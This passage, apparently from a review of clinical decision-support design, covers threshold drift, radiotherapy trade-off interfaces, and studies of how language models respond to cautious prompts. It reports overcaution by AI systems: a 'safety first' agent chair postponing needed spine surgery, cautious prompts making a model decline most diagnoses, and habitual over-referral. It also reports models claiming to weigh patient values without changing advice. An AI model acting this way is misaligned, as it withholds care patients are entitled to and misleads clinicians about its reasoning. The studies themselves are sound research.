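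Some updates leave the meaning of a score almost unchanged. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of the mammography program Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version gave 10.1% of them the top score of 10, and the newer one 10.7%. In the newer version, each of the ten scores covers roughly a tenth of the examinations, so the developers may have scaled the scores to keep these shares steady. A clinic that looked more closely at every examination scored 10 would have had about as much work after the update as before. The share of screen-detected cancers with that score rose from 87% to 94%.

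Even so, the newer version gave the top score to some different women. Among 200 cancers found between screenings, 23 gained the top score with the newer version and 24 lost it, so a clinic that checked only the totals would have seen almost no change.

**Changes outside the software.** The same threshold can also have a different effect when the patients or the equipment change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography program, which ran alongside normal care at two British screening services in 2023 without affecting any patient. The researchers had set its threshold with data from 2016. The program would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the researchers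 made the threshold stricter, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. At the second service, the rate was still about twice that of the human readers, so one adjustment was not enough.

Newer machines may be part of the reason. In the same researchers' analysis of older screening data, the program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model by the same manufacturer. At a screening service in Scotland, a software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women whom another AI program would have recalled, although nobody had updated the program itself.

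A change in missed cancers would take much longer to detect than a change in recalls. Screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women in the live part of Kelly and colleagues' study, and some missed cancers would not be found for years. A service that monitors only its recall rate may return to its old workload without regaining its earlier sensitivity.

Fehr and colleagues want regulators to make companies disclose what has changed in each version and advise users on how to adopt it. Qin and colleagues propose an independent centre that would test new versions quickly on X-rays from several parts of the world. Both proposals would spare each programme from having to discover the change itself. But a central test could not replace a local one, because each programme's machines and patients also affect the threshold.

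### A cautious clinician with a cautious tool

A clinician who doesn't know how much caution a tool already applies may add the same caution again. For example, the infant hip tool described earlier subtracts a safety margin of 10.75 degrees because ultrasound measurements are rough. A measurement of 72 degrees would become 61.25, just above the minimum of 60. If the screen showed only the lower figure, a doctor who knew that ultrasound is rough might allow for that error again, regard the hip as borderline and order an X-ray.

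Extra caution helps less when the tool is already cautious. Suppose a doctor uses setting A or B with the original 1,000 patients, and also tests one in five of those the tool does not flag, chosen at random. With A, 146 extra tests would find two more ill patients, or 73 tests for each. With B, 177 extra tests would find six more, or about 30 for each. A good doctor would choose better than at random, but A would still leave fewer missed patients to find.

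It is uncertain how often clinicians behave like this. The closest evidence is that students did extra checking in the simulated cancer task. However, the strong response to false alarms that Meyer and Sheridan describe could lead clinicians to discount a sensitive tool's alerts, which would cancel some of its caution instead of doubling it. Researchers could find out by giving clinicians the same cases at two settings and recording how they treated both flagged and unflagged patients.

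A sensible precaution is to show the estimate and the allowance for error separately. The doctor would then see that the angle measured 72 degrees, that the tool subtracted 10.75 degrees, and that the hip still passed. This suggestion comes from the reasoning above, not from a trial. Some doctors might prefer the raw figure and ignore the allowance.

### Choosing the setting that agrees

A clinician who can change the setting after seeing the recommendation may keep changing it until the recommendation matches their own judgment. They may do this in good faith, because a doctor who feels sure that a patient is well may conclude that a sensitive preset was wrong for this case.

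A doctor who switches settings until the tool agrees with them gets the weaker protection of each setting. Suppose again that A and B are two thresholds on one score. If the doctor wrongly believes that an ill patient is well, A would flag the patient 90% of the time, but if they can switch to B, only 70% of such patients remain flagged under both settings. If the doctor wrongly believes that a well patient is ill, B would leave the patient unflagged 95% of the time, but if they can switch to A, only 80% remain unflagged under both. The tool therefore has the sensitivity of B when the doctor doubts the disease and the specificity of A when they suspect it. With a slider that covers the whole range of scores, the doctor could make the tool agree with them about every patient.

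The records would then be misleading too. They would show a clinician who nearly always agreed with the tool, and a hospital might take this as a sign of trust or good judgement, even though the tool had little chance to change the clinician's mind.

The evidence for selective use concerns whether clinicians use a tool, not which setting they choose. In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 119 radiologists could decide whether to use an AI program. They used it for 260,739 of 463,094 women, or 56%. The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it. Because the radiologists chose when to use the program, a fair comparison has to allow for differences between the women and readers in the two groups. The study shows that clinicians use an optional tool for some patients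 and not others, but it provides no evidence that they were looking for agreement.

Hospitals could ask clinicians to choose a setting before they see the recommendation, and record any later change along with the reason. This log would also help measure the problem. If clinicians were looking for agreement, most changes would come right after the tool contradicted them, and few after it agreed. Banning later changes would probably go too far, because a surprising recommendation sometimes makes a doctor notice that the setting doesn't suit the patient.

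## How can the trade-off be shown to the person choosing?

Radiotherapy researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s. More radiation to a tumour usually means more radiation to the organs beside it, so every treatment plan is a compromise. In ordinary practice, a doctor writes a prescription and a dosimetrist designs the plan by running an optimisation program, looking at the result, changing the settings and running it again. The doctor often doesn't see the doses until the plan is ready for approval, after the dosimetrist has settled many of the compromises.

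### Pareto navigation

*Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013) describes an alternative called Pareto surface navigation, in which doctors and planners explore the possible plans interactively to see what they would give up for each gain. *Pareto navigation* (Monz, Küfer and colleagues, 2007) explains how one version works.

A computer first calculates a set of plans, often several dozen, that all lie on the Pareto front. This takes a long time, but nobody has to watch. The planner then explores the plans on a screen, and the software mixes them to fill the gaps. If x₁ to xₘ are the beam intensities in the stored plans, a mixed plan is

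v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₘxₘ

where the shares v₁ to vₘ are zero or more and add up to 1. With equal shares of two plans, each beam has the average of its two intensities. A few dozen stored plans therefore give the planner a continuous range to choose from.

The screen shows a star with an axis for each measure, such as the dose to the bladder. A grey band marks the values still available on each axis, and a white line marks the current plan. Each axis has two controls:

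- The **selector** changes the current plan. The planner drags it to a better value on one axis, and the software finds a plan with that value that worsens the other measures as little as possible.
- The **restrictor** rules out every plan beyond a certain value on its axis. The grey band then shrinks on the other axes too, so the planner can see what a limit would cost and undo it if the cost is too high.

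"As little as possible" has an exact meaning here. Let rᵢ be the current value of measure i and fᵢ its new value, with lower values being better. When the planner sets measure j to a value τ, the software chooses the mix that

minimises the largest fᵢ − rᵢ among the other measures, subject to fⱼ = τ and fᵢ ≤ bᵢ

where bᵢ is the limit set by the restrictor. Suppose a planner lowers the bladder dose, and two mixes would achieve this. One raises the rectum dose by 4 units and the bowel dose by 1. The other raises both by 3. The software picks the second, because its largest increase is smaller, although its total increase is larger.

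So even this slider contains a judgement about which organ should be worse off, and the result depends on how the developers scaled the measures. Unlike with the sliders in the previous section, the planner sees at once what gets worse and can shift that loss elsewhere with another control. The software uses an approximation so that it can update the display several times a second. The mixed plan is at least as good on every measure as the approximation predicts.

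Pareto navigation has two limits. With more than five or six measures, representing the front well may require too many stored plans. The options also have to be mixable, and while two radiation plans can be blended into an intermediate one, there is no drug halfway between two antibiotics. Monz and colleagues warn that when the set of best options has gaps, small movements of a control can cause abrupt changes, as in the earlier example where the recommendation jumped from the broadest drug to the narrowest.

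### Planning time and plan quality

Navigation seems to save planners time. In *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a 2024 study of stomach cancer, the median active planning time was 37 minutes with navigation and 91 minutes with conventional optimisation. Both methods met the clinical requirements for every patient. The navigated plans spared healthy tissue better, but the dose within the target was slightly less even.

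The method may also help people with little experience. Kierkels, Visser and colleagues (2015), in *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners*, had three novices plan treatments for head and neck cancer with sliders. A table with coloured markers showed which clinical criteria the current plan met and steered the novices away from most unacceptable plans. Their results may therefore not be due to the sliders alone.

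More sliders are not necessarily better. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (2025) describes head and neck planning with 15 selected objectives but only nine sliders, where navigation took an average of 27 minutes. The paper suggests that fewer objectives could save time, and says it "remains to be seen" whether the method leads to better decisions for individual patients.

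*Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* (Müller, Shih and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens when doctors move the sliders themselves. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital made new plans for 22 of their former patients, without seeing the plans dosimetrists had made for the actual treatment. They had about nine sliders for each prostate case and 15 for each brain tumour. Two weeks later, the doctors compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which. A second doctor, who had made none of the plans, also judged the prostate cases.

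| | Preferred the doctor's plan | Preferred the dosimetrist's plan | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, doctor who made the plan | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, doctor who made the plan | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Prostate, second doctor | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The doctors considered all the plans acceptable, and the differences in preference could be due to chance. Still, when doctors could see and control every trade-off, they did not reliably produce plans they preferred two weeks later. The dosimetrists also used navigation software and had far more practice with it, so the study compares two groups of users rather than sliders with an older method.

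The doctors made different compromises. Their prostate plans gave less high-dose radiation to the bladder and rectum but covered less of the safety margin around the target. Their brain plans gave higher doses to both the tumour and the brainstem. The doctors also seemed to learn from the display, making remarks such as "that was a good deal" as they moved the sliders.

With practice, doctors took about 7 minutes on a prostate plan, the same as the estimated time they spend on ordinary planning. A brain plan took them 15 minutes instead of an estimated 20 to 25. The estimates for ordinary planning came partly from interviews with staff, so the saving is uncertain. Experience may affect which plan doctors choose as well as how fast they choose it. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* (2018) reports that the results of navigation vary noticeably between doctors and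 that choosing is especially demanding for those who have rarely done it.

A department could avoid navigation by fixing its priorities in advance. *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation* (2013) tested iCycle, a program that follows a "wish list" of strict limits and ranked goals to produce one plan. For 20 patients with head and neck cancer, treating doctors compared iCycle's plans with ones a dosimetrist had made by hand, and chose iCycle's in 97% of the comparisons. This is strong evidence that a single well-designed preset can satisfy doctors, but iCycle also optimised beam directions, which may explain part of its advantage. The study did not compare iCycle with a slider.

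### Aims, limits and a short list of plans

ALMo, the planner for internal radiotherapy of cervical cancer described earlier, combines sliders with a table of options. Clinicians use the sliders to adjust the aim and limit for each organ, and the software finds plans that fit.

It converts each dose into a score. A dose at the limit scores 0, a dose at the aim scores 1, and a dose halfway between scores 0.5. The score rises more slowly once the dose is below the aim, and for the bladder it stops rising at 425 centigray. A dose above the limit rules the plan out. The clinician therefore only has to say which doses would be good and which would be unacceptable, not how many units of bladder dose are worth one unit of bowel dose.

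The software still doesn't know how much the clinician cares about each organ, so it looks for a short list that would suit many different priorities. For any set of weights λ, it compares the best plan on the list with the best plan available anywhere, and it chooses the list M that

maximises the smallest value, over all λ, of (best score in M) / (best score among all plans)

If this value were 0.95, the list would include a plan with at least 95% of the best possible score, whatever the clinician's weights.

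Chen and colleagues illustrate the display with ten plans for one patient, five of which appear below. The organ doses, in centigray, are those reached in the most heavily irradiated two cubic centimetres.

| Share of target receiving the full dose | Bladder (aim 513, limit 601) | Rectum (aim 352, limit 464) | Bowel (aim 411, limit 464) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.1% | 409 | 292 | 392 |
| 95.3% | 431 | 306 | 400 |
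| 96.6% | 439 | 308 | 406 |
| 98.2% | 450 | 314 | 419 |
| 99.7% | 482 | 338 | 462 |

The table makes the rising price of tumour coverage easy to see. Going from 88.1% to 96.6% adds 13 centigray to the bowel dose, or about 1.6 for each percentage point. Going from 96.6% to 99.7% adds another 56, or about 18 for each point, and brings the bowel almost to its limit. A preset called "high coverage" would hide this. (One of the other five plans exceeds the bowel limit by 2 centigray, presumably because the software optimises approximations of these doses. Clinicians therefore still need to check the figures.)

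The researchers tested ALMo on 25 past cases. For the first 20, the software produced three plans per patient, and a clinician graded the one closest to their preferences against the plan used in treatment. Thirteen (65%) were better, three by a large margin. The other seven had minor deficiencies, a grade that included plans with no improvement in tumour coverage or organ doses. An older navigation method produced plans with major deficiencies in 18 of the 20 cases. Its poor grades were to be expected, because it does not control small areas of very high dose, which the grading scheme penalises heavily.

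In the other five cases, members of the team adjusted the aims and limits themselves. Planning averaged 17.6 minutes, compared with 30 to 90 minutes in published reports of conventional planning. Three of the five plans were slightly better than the original and two had minor deficiencies. The time saving is plausible, but the published times come from different patients and clinics, and nobody has yet tested ALMo with a patient under anaesthesia.

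ALMo also displays scans of each plan so that clinicians don't have to open other software. This display was enough to judge 10 of 15 plans. It worked best for quickly rejecting poor plans, while clinicians usually checked acceptable-looking ones more fully elsewhere. A summary of the trade-off can help a clinician narrow the options even if it isn't detailed enough to approve one.

### Several treatments within a stated loss

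Instead of having a strategy setting, a tool can also offer every treatment that is nearly as good as the best one. The clinician then chooses among them using other criteria, such as side effects or the patient's preferences. In the earlier example, where three drugs would work with probabilities of 60%, 79% and 88%, a tool with a permitted loss of ten percentage points would offer the last two. This resembles the priority order with a tolerated loss, except that the clinician makes the final choice.

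Small losses can add up when a patient needs treatment for years. If each of five annual choices cost a patient up to 0.01 of a year in good health, the total loss could reach 0.05, even though every single choice looked harmless. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, developed a method that limits the total. They define the loss from a set of menus, one for each situation a patient might be in, as

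the largest value, over all plausible forecasts M, of V*(M) − W(M)

where V*(M) is the patient's expected health under the best possible treatment policy if forecast M is right, and W(M) is their expected health if the doctor always makes the least favourable choice on the menu. If the loss stays within the limit, then any sequence of choices from the menus does too.

The method was applied to drugs for high blood pressure in a simulated population that included about 32 million adults with more than one admissible treatment. With the limit set at 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, equal to about 11 days in full health, the method could offer alternatives to 93.6% of these adults. The least favourable choices meant an average loss of 0.0067 quality-adjusted life-years, or about two and a half days.

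When the researchers built the menus without allowing for uncertainty about future blood pressure and cholesterol, the menus met the limit for only 0.2% of these adults. A tool that simply listed every treatment with a similar predicted result could therefore make its options look much safer than they are.

This design suits clinicians who want some freedom without having to adjust a control, as several sleep scorers seemed to. Someone still has to decide what counts as a loss and how much of it to permit. For example, a menu based on life-years could include a drug that a patient would find intolerable. The results come entirely from models, so they show that near-equal options often exist but don't show whether doctors choose well among them.

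### Plans that state what would change them

Sometimes the choice between a cautious and an aggressive treatment depends on a fact that nobody has checked yet. A tool can then give a conditional plan that names a preferred treatment, the alternatives, and the findings that should make the doctor switch.

In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model tool that writes such plans. One case was a 68-year-old with scarred lungs who needed continuous oxygen and whose lung cancer had probably returned after surgery. The tool put conservative local radiotherapy first. The plan was to go ahead if tests confirmed the recurrence and showed that the lungs could tolerate treatment. If they did not, the plan was to move to gentler palliative treatment or supportive care. If the answer remained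 unclear, the plan was to keep to the conservative option and reassess.

For the main comparison, 250 physicians from 98 Chinese institutions each wrote plans for nine cases. They worked on three cases without help, three with reference material and three with the tool. Specialists had written six requirements for each case, and the researchers scored how fully each plan met those that applied.

| Support | Average score out of 100 |
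|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| Reference material | 61.1 |
| Conditional-plan tool | 66.3 |

The tool raised the score by 12.9 points compared with no help, but reference material alone accounted for almost 8 of these points. The tool helped most with describing alternative treatments and the conditions for using them, raising that part of the score by 20.6 points compared with no help.

The score measures what physicians wrote, not what happened to patients, and plans score higher for including the kind of content the tool is built to supply. The score still has some value, because plans with higher scores also tended to be more acceptable to physicians who judged each plan as a whole. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, a digital health company in Beijing.

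The tool's own plans, written in the same format, were shorter and scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who had its help. The physicians may have left out good advice or had sound reasons to reject some of it. Either way, a condition shown on the screen may not reach the final plan.

Conditional plans make uncertainty about facts visible, but they are less suited to disagreements about values. A scan can show whether a cancer has spread, but not how much breathlessness a patient would accept for a better chance of controlling it. A conditional plan can list the patient's goals as something the answer depends on, so the doctor at least knows what to ask.

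### Risk under each treatment

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built several interfaces for doctors who treat sepsis in intensive care. In one of them, the doctor selects a treatment plan and sees the patient's predicted risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan, along with how often similar patients received it. Selecting another plan changes the figures, so the doctor can compare the consequences without asking the tool for a recommendation.

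The researchers interviewed and observed six intensive care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while using the interfaces on difficult cases. Some of the information displayed prompted physicians to consider alternatives, and some helped them resolve contradictions or settle on a plan. Physicians valued information that addressed the part of the decision they were unsure about and added to what they already knew. The study helps explain how a display might influence a decision, but it was not designed to show whether patients would do better.

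A display like this can hide a trade-off if it shows only one risk. Giving a patient more fluid might make them less likely to need a second-line drug but also lead to fluid in the lungs. A doctor who saw only the first risk would see a reason to give more fluid but no reason to stop. If the predictions are based on data from past patients, a treatment may also appear to raise a risk that was already high when the doctor chose that treatment.

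### What information helps people judge the advice?

Developers often describe a tool by its overall accuracy. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested whether this helps. They asked 272 American adults to judge whether 40 people earned more or less than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and working hours. One group worked alone. The other groups saw predictions from an AI that was right 80% of the time, with different amounts of information about its reliability. Everyone learned after each decision whether they had been right.

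The last three columns of the table compare the odds of following the AI with the odds for people who saw only its predictions. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high. "Warned" and "misleading" both refer to cases where the AI was wrong. The reliability figure on the screen was low in the "warned" cases and high in the "misleading" ones. People who received only the overall accuracy saw neither kind of figure, but their results can be compared on the same cases.

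| Information shown | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong, figure warned | AI wrong, figure misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

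Stating the overall accuracy made people somewhat more likely to follow the AI but did not clearly improve their decisions. This makes sense, because people can't tell from a single figure of 80% which fifth of the predictions are wrong. Information about each case did help. People who saw the AI's confidence, or its accuracy on similar people, did significantly better than those without AI. They also did better than those who saw only the prediction, by 3.5 percentage points with the AI's confidence and 2.5 with its accuracy on similar people, though the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

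Both kinds of information also made people more likely to follow wrong advice when the figure was misleading. When the AI was confident but wrong, people who saw its accuracy on similar people were more likely to accept the wrong advice than people who saw no reliability figure. They did somewhat better than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not statistically significant. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for medicine from the same experiment and describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident", which these results don't support well.

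More information does not always help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved 25% of reasoning problems alone and between 54% and 61% with an AI's predictions. Adding explanations, heatmaps and probabilities brought no clear gain. These people were much less accurate than the AI, so they may have had little basis for deciding when to reject its advice. In the income experiment, people were almost as accurate as the AI and could make better use of a warning. In their own specialty, most clinicians are probably closer to the people in the income experiment.

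None of these participants chose a strategy, but the income experiment suggests that a sensitivity figure for patients like the one being treated may be more useful than one for all patients. For instance, a tool might show that, at the current setting, it missed the disease in 3 of the last 40 similar patients who had it. This would complement a figure for how often alerts are right, which the engineering students found useful. But such figures are often uncertain. With 3 misses in 40, the true rate could be from about 2% to 20%, and matching patients more closely would shrink the group and add to the uncertainty.

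### Comparing the designs

Researchers tested these designs on different tasks and with different users, so the results can't rank them.

| Design | What the user sees | Effort | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | One option at a time, and how the other measures change | High with many measures; 7 to 27 minutes per plan in the studies above | Less planning time, but doctors did not clearly prefer the plans they made themselves |
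| Preset | A name, and its results if the developer supplies them | Very low | Doctors nearly always chose plans from iCycle's fixed priorities over manual ones |
| Option table | Several complete options with their results side by side | Moderate; the user has to compare rows | ALMo did well on 25 past cases, but not yet in live use |
| Near-equal set | Treatments within a stated loss of the best | Low for the clinician; someone must set the limit first | Computer models of blood pressure treatment |
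| Conditional plan | A preferred treatment, alternatives and reasons to switch | Reading the plan and checking its conditions | 250 physicians wrote fuller plans; effect on patients unknown |
| Risk under each treatment | Predicted risk for whichever plan the user selects | One step for each plan | 25 physicians thinking aloud |

A slider is worth the effort when options blend smoothly, the case is unusual and the clinician has several minutes. An endoscopist in the middle of a colonoscopy doesn't have that time, so a choice between two presets is more realistic. The presets need figures beside their names. In the earlier example, these could be "finds 90 of 100 ill patients, with 180 false alarms" and "finds 70 of 100, with 45 false alarms", recalculated for the clinic's own patients.

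For a choice among a few drugs, a table is probably better than a slider. The weighted-sum slider in the previous section never recommended the middle one of three drugs, but a table would list all three. The doctor could see that switching from the broad drug to the middle one gives up four percentage points for a drug three steps narrower, and that switching from the middle one to the narrow one gives up only two more points for another four steps.

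## Do language-model tools follow the strategy they are given?

An instruction such as "be cautious" has no fixed effect on a language model. The model may flag more patients, different patients, or the same patients with more warnings. A hospital can use past cases to estimate the effect of lowering a threshold, but a developer can find out what an instruction does only by running the model on the same cases with and without the instruction.

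In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) told each of five clinical language models that it was a "cautious" or a "bold" emergency physician and had it decide whether 1,667 patients should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B recommended emergency care for 72% of patients when "cautious" and 69% when "bold". MedGemma-27B recommended it for 85% when "cautious" and 87% when "bold". These differences are small, but a clinic that chose "cautious" to avoid missing emergencies would have got slightly fewer emergency referrals from MedGemma than if it had chosen "bold".

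The word "cautious" or "bold" may change how careful an answer sounds more than it changes the decision. On a separate set of patient questions, language models grading the answers tended to rate the "cautious" versions as safer than the "bold" ones.

### When the patient states a preference

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* measured how much four models changed their advice when a patient stated a preference. It used two cases based on the notes of American Medicaid patients. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model received each case once with no stated preference and once with each of 12 preferences, such as wanting the safest option even if it offered less benefit.

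The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). The study's sensitivity index is

|rating with the preference − rating without it| / 4

where 4 is the largest possible change. Eight of the statements should have moved the rating in a particular direction. The table gives the average change in points.

| Model | Rating with no preference | Average change | Moved in the expected direction |
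|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

All four models always reported acknowledging the patient's values and nearly always reported that the values had influenced the recommendation. Yet the ratings moved by only 13 to 27% of the possible range (the paper's text gives 3 to 7%, which doesn't fit its own index). When the patient put quality of life ahead of length of life, for example, Gemini reported taking this into account, but its rating did not change in either case.

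The averages probably make the gap look larger than it is. The system prompt instructed the models to include preferences in their reasoning and gave them a box to tick when they had, so perfect acknowledgement is weak evidence that the preferences affected their reasoning. Some preferences, such as wanting to hear all the options, also give no reason to treat more or less aggressively.

The starting rating also affects how much a tool's rating can change. Claude's rating started at 2, so it could fall by only one point. It rose by two points for a patient willing to take risks and fell by half a point for one who wanted the safest option. GPT-5.2's rating started higher and changed more for the cautious patient than for the risk-taker. The same words from a patient can therefore have a large effect on one tool and a small effect on another.

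Six extra instructions did little to help GPT-5.2 on the cardiac case. Two of them, which told the model to score each treatment against several criteria and to state its default leanings first, raised the number of ratings that moved as expected from four to five out of eight. Having the model list the patient's values before answering made its ratings move slightly less. None of these differences was statistically significant. The study is best read as a pilot because it used only two cases, ran each once and had no clinician check the ratings.

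### A "safety first" surgical chair

A longer and more forceful instruction can have a very large effect. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department with seven language-model agents in roles such as radiologist and anaesthetist. The agents discussed 20 published cases in which wear in the neck was compressing the spinal cord. The chairing agent then decided whether to operate now, order more tests first or treat without surgery. The opening reports on each case were identical in every run, and only the instructions to the chair and its deputy changed.

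One chair's governing principle was "safety first: avoid anything that could turn into a dispute". Its instructions were to magnify any risk colleagues raised, seek more evidence, shift the decision onto the family and prefer to avoid surgery. An autocratic chair had to decide quickly and reject objections, a consultative chair had to ask junior colleagues for their opinions, and a neutral chair had no prescribed style. Each chair decided every case three times.

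| | Neutral | Consultative | Autocratic | "Safety first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| More tests first | 42% | 48% | 7% | 95% |
| Treat without surgery | 2% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Surgery intended, now or later | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Cases where all three runs agreed | 50% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 25% | 25% | 81% | 86% |

The "safety first" chair accepted delay to guard against disputes and surgical risk, but delay can be harmful if the spinal cord deteriorates in the meantime. It ordered an average of 5.1 tests, compared with 2.8 for the neutral chair. In the six cases with a clear need for surgery, it never chose to operate immediately, while the neutral chair did so in two-thirds of its runs.

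The chair was instructed to prefer treatment without surgery, but it chose this in only two of 60 runs and postponed the operation instead. It also judged that surgery was indicated in 53% of runs, compared with 93% for the neutral chair. So the instruction seems to have changed the model's assessment of the patients as well as its decision about when to act, whereas moving a threshold would not have changed the assessment.

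**Consistency and bias.** Even 90% agreement between runs isn't necessarily a sign of reliability, because a chair that gives the same answer 95% of the time, whatever the case, will give it three times in a row in 86% of cases (0.95³). Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for this, was 0.31 for both the neutral and the "safety first" chair. Bai and colleagues describe the change as trading noise for bias. By bias they mean a systematic shift away from the neutral chair's decisions, not from a known right answer. No clinician has yet graded the decisions.

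In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and his scans suggested both a compressed spinal cord and excess fluid in the brain. The neutral chair reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same operation every time but never mentioned the fluid. The man's real surgeons had performed that operation, but his walking kept getting worse and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid.

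The wording changed the side effects of the strategy more than its main effect, a large drop in immediate operations. A "safety first" chair described only as an anxious person who feared blame still operated at once in just 15% of runs, but it involved the family in the decision in 7.5% of runs, compared with 78% under the explicit rules. On a subset of ten cases, the drop in immediate operations also appeared with another model and with reworded rules. The deputy's instructions changed along with the chair's, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

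### What a safety reminder costs

Shorter reminders can also reduce harmful choices. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study, published in *Communications Medicine*, in which a team led by Mount Sinai tested 20 open-weight models on 601 prepared cases. The models received clinical instructions, some of them unsafe, and chose between harmful and safe actions. The reminders encouraged them to check or escalate a request that conflicted with safety. Harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1% overall, with decreases in 19 of the 20 models.

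This reduction of about two-fifths is useful, but it concerns obedience to unsafe orders rather than the balance between missed cases and false alarms. The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers ran each case ten times under the same conditions, all ten responses were of the same type in only 80.4% of the sets, and some other sets contained both safe and harmful choices. One good answer after adding a reminder is therefore weak evidence that the reminder works reliably.

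Nordqvist does not report how often the reminders led models to question or escalate safe instructions. This matters because a model that questioned every order would make very few harmful choices but would be useless on a ward.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, measured a loss of this kind. Four models answered medical questions with an ordinary prompt and with a cautious one. The cautious prompt required them to list the evidence they had and lacked, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the evidence was insufficient. An answer counted as unsafe if it was definite without enough information to support it. The last column covers cases with enough information for a diagnosis.

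| Model | Unsafe answers, ordinary prompt | Unsafe answers, cautious prompt | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 15% | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 51% | −58 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 27% | −2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12% | 6% | −10 points |

The same prompt barely affected GPT-5.5's share of correct diagnoses, but Gemini's fell from 75% to 17% because it usually declined to give a diagnosis. Overall, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. The average drop is only 19 points if the four models are weighted equally, so Gemini presumably supplied a large share of the cases used to calculate the overall 30-point drop.

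The benefit is probably smaller than the table suggests. Another language model classified the answers as safe or unsafe, and by its classifications the overall reduction in unsafe answers was 24.7 percentage points. When a second model classified the same answers, the reduction was 13.1 points. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the answers that only the stricter model had classified as unsafe, and they considered all 46 they could assess to be safe. A language model also graded the diagnoses, and no clinicians checked its grades, so the measured losses in diagnostic performance are provisional too.

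Some of the benefit came from the prompt's layout. In a smaller test, the ordinary prompt produced unsafe answers 47% of the time. Adding the cautious prompt's headings without its instruction to hold back reduced that rate by 9 percentage points, and adding the instruction reduced it by another 15. Using the same headings with an order to commit to an answer raised the rate to 80%. A developer who compares a structured, cautious prompt with a plain one could therefore wrongly attribute the whole improvement to the caution.

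### Over-referral

A test that counts only missed emergencies can't detect excessive caution. In *IyàwóBench* (2026), a test based on fever cases in Nigerian primary care, six models assessed 100 emergencies and never recommended treating a patient on the spot instead of referring them. A tool that referred everyone would get the same perfect score. The paper acknowledges that a general tendency to refer may explain part of the result, and that checking this would require analyzing patients who did not need referral.

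Other evidence suggests that models refer people readily. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* examined four models' answers to 227 real patient questions. Depending on the model, 74 to 89% of answers contained an explicit or urgent referral. The referrals became more urgent as the questions did, so the models were adjusting their advice to the question. These figures don't show how many of the referrals were unnecessary. But if a tool already refers most people, a "safety first" prompt can prevent few additional missed emergencies and could mainly add needless visits.

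Developers can also try to make a model more alert by changing its internal workings. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) did this with a triage model by adjusting its internal representation of medical hazards. On 132 hazardous cases written by physicians, the best version of the method made the model catch 17 of the 85 it had missed, but also made it miss 25 of the 47 it had detected. Adjusting randomly chosen concepts had no clearly different effect, so the method was not a usable control for caution.

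### Stating how bad each error is

Models follow a strategy more predictably when the prompt includes a number. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, 2026) told models how bad it was to miss an emergency relative to sending someone to hospital needlessly. They tested seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1, on six models, each at three levels of reasoning, using 1,248 versions of written triage cases.

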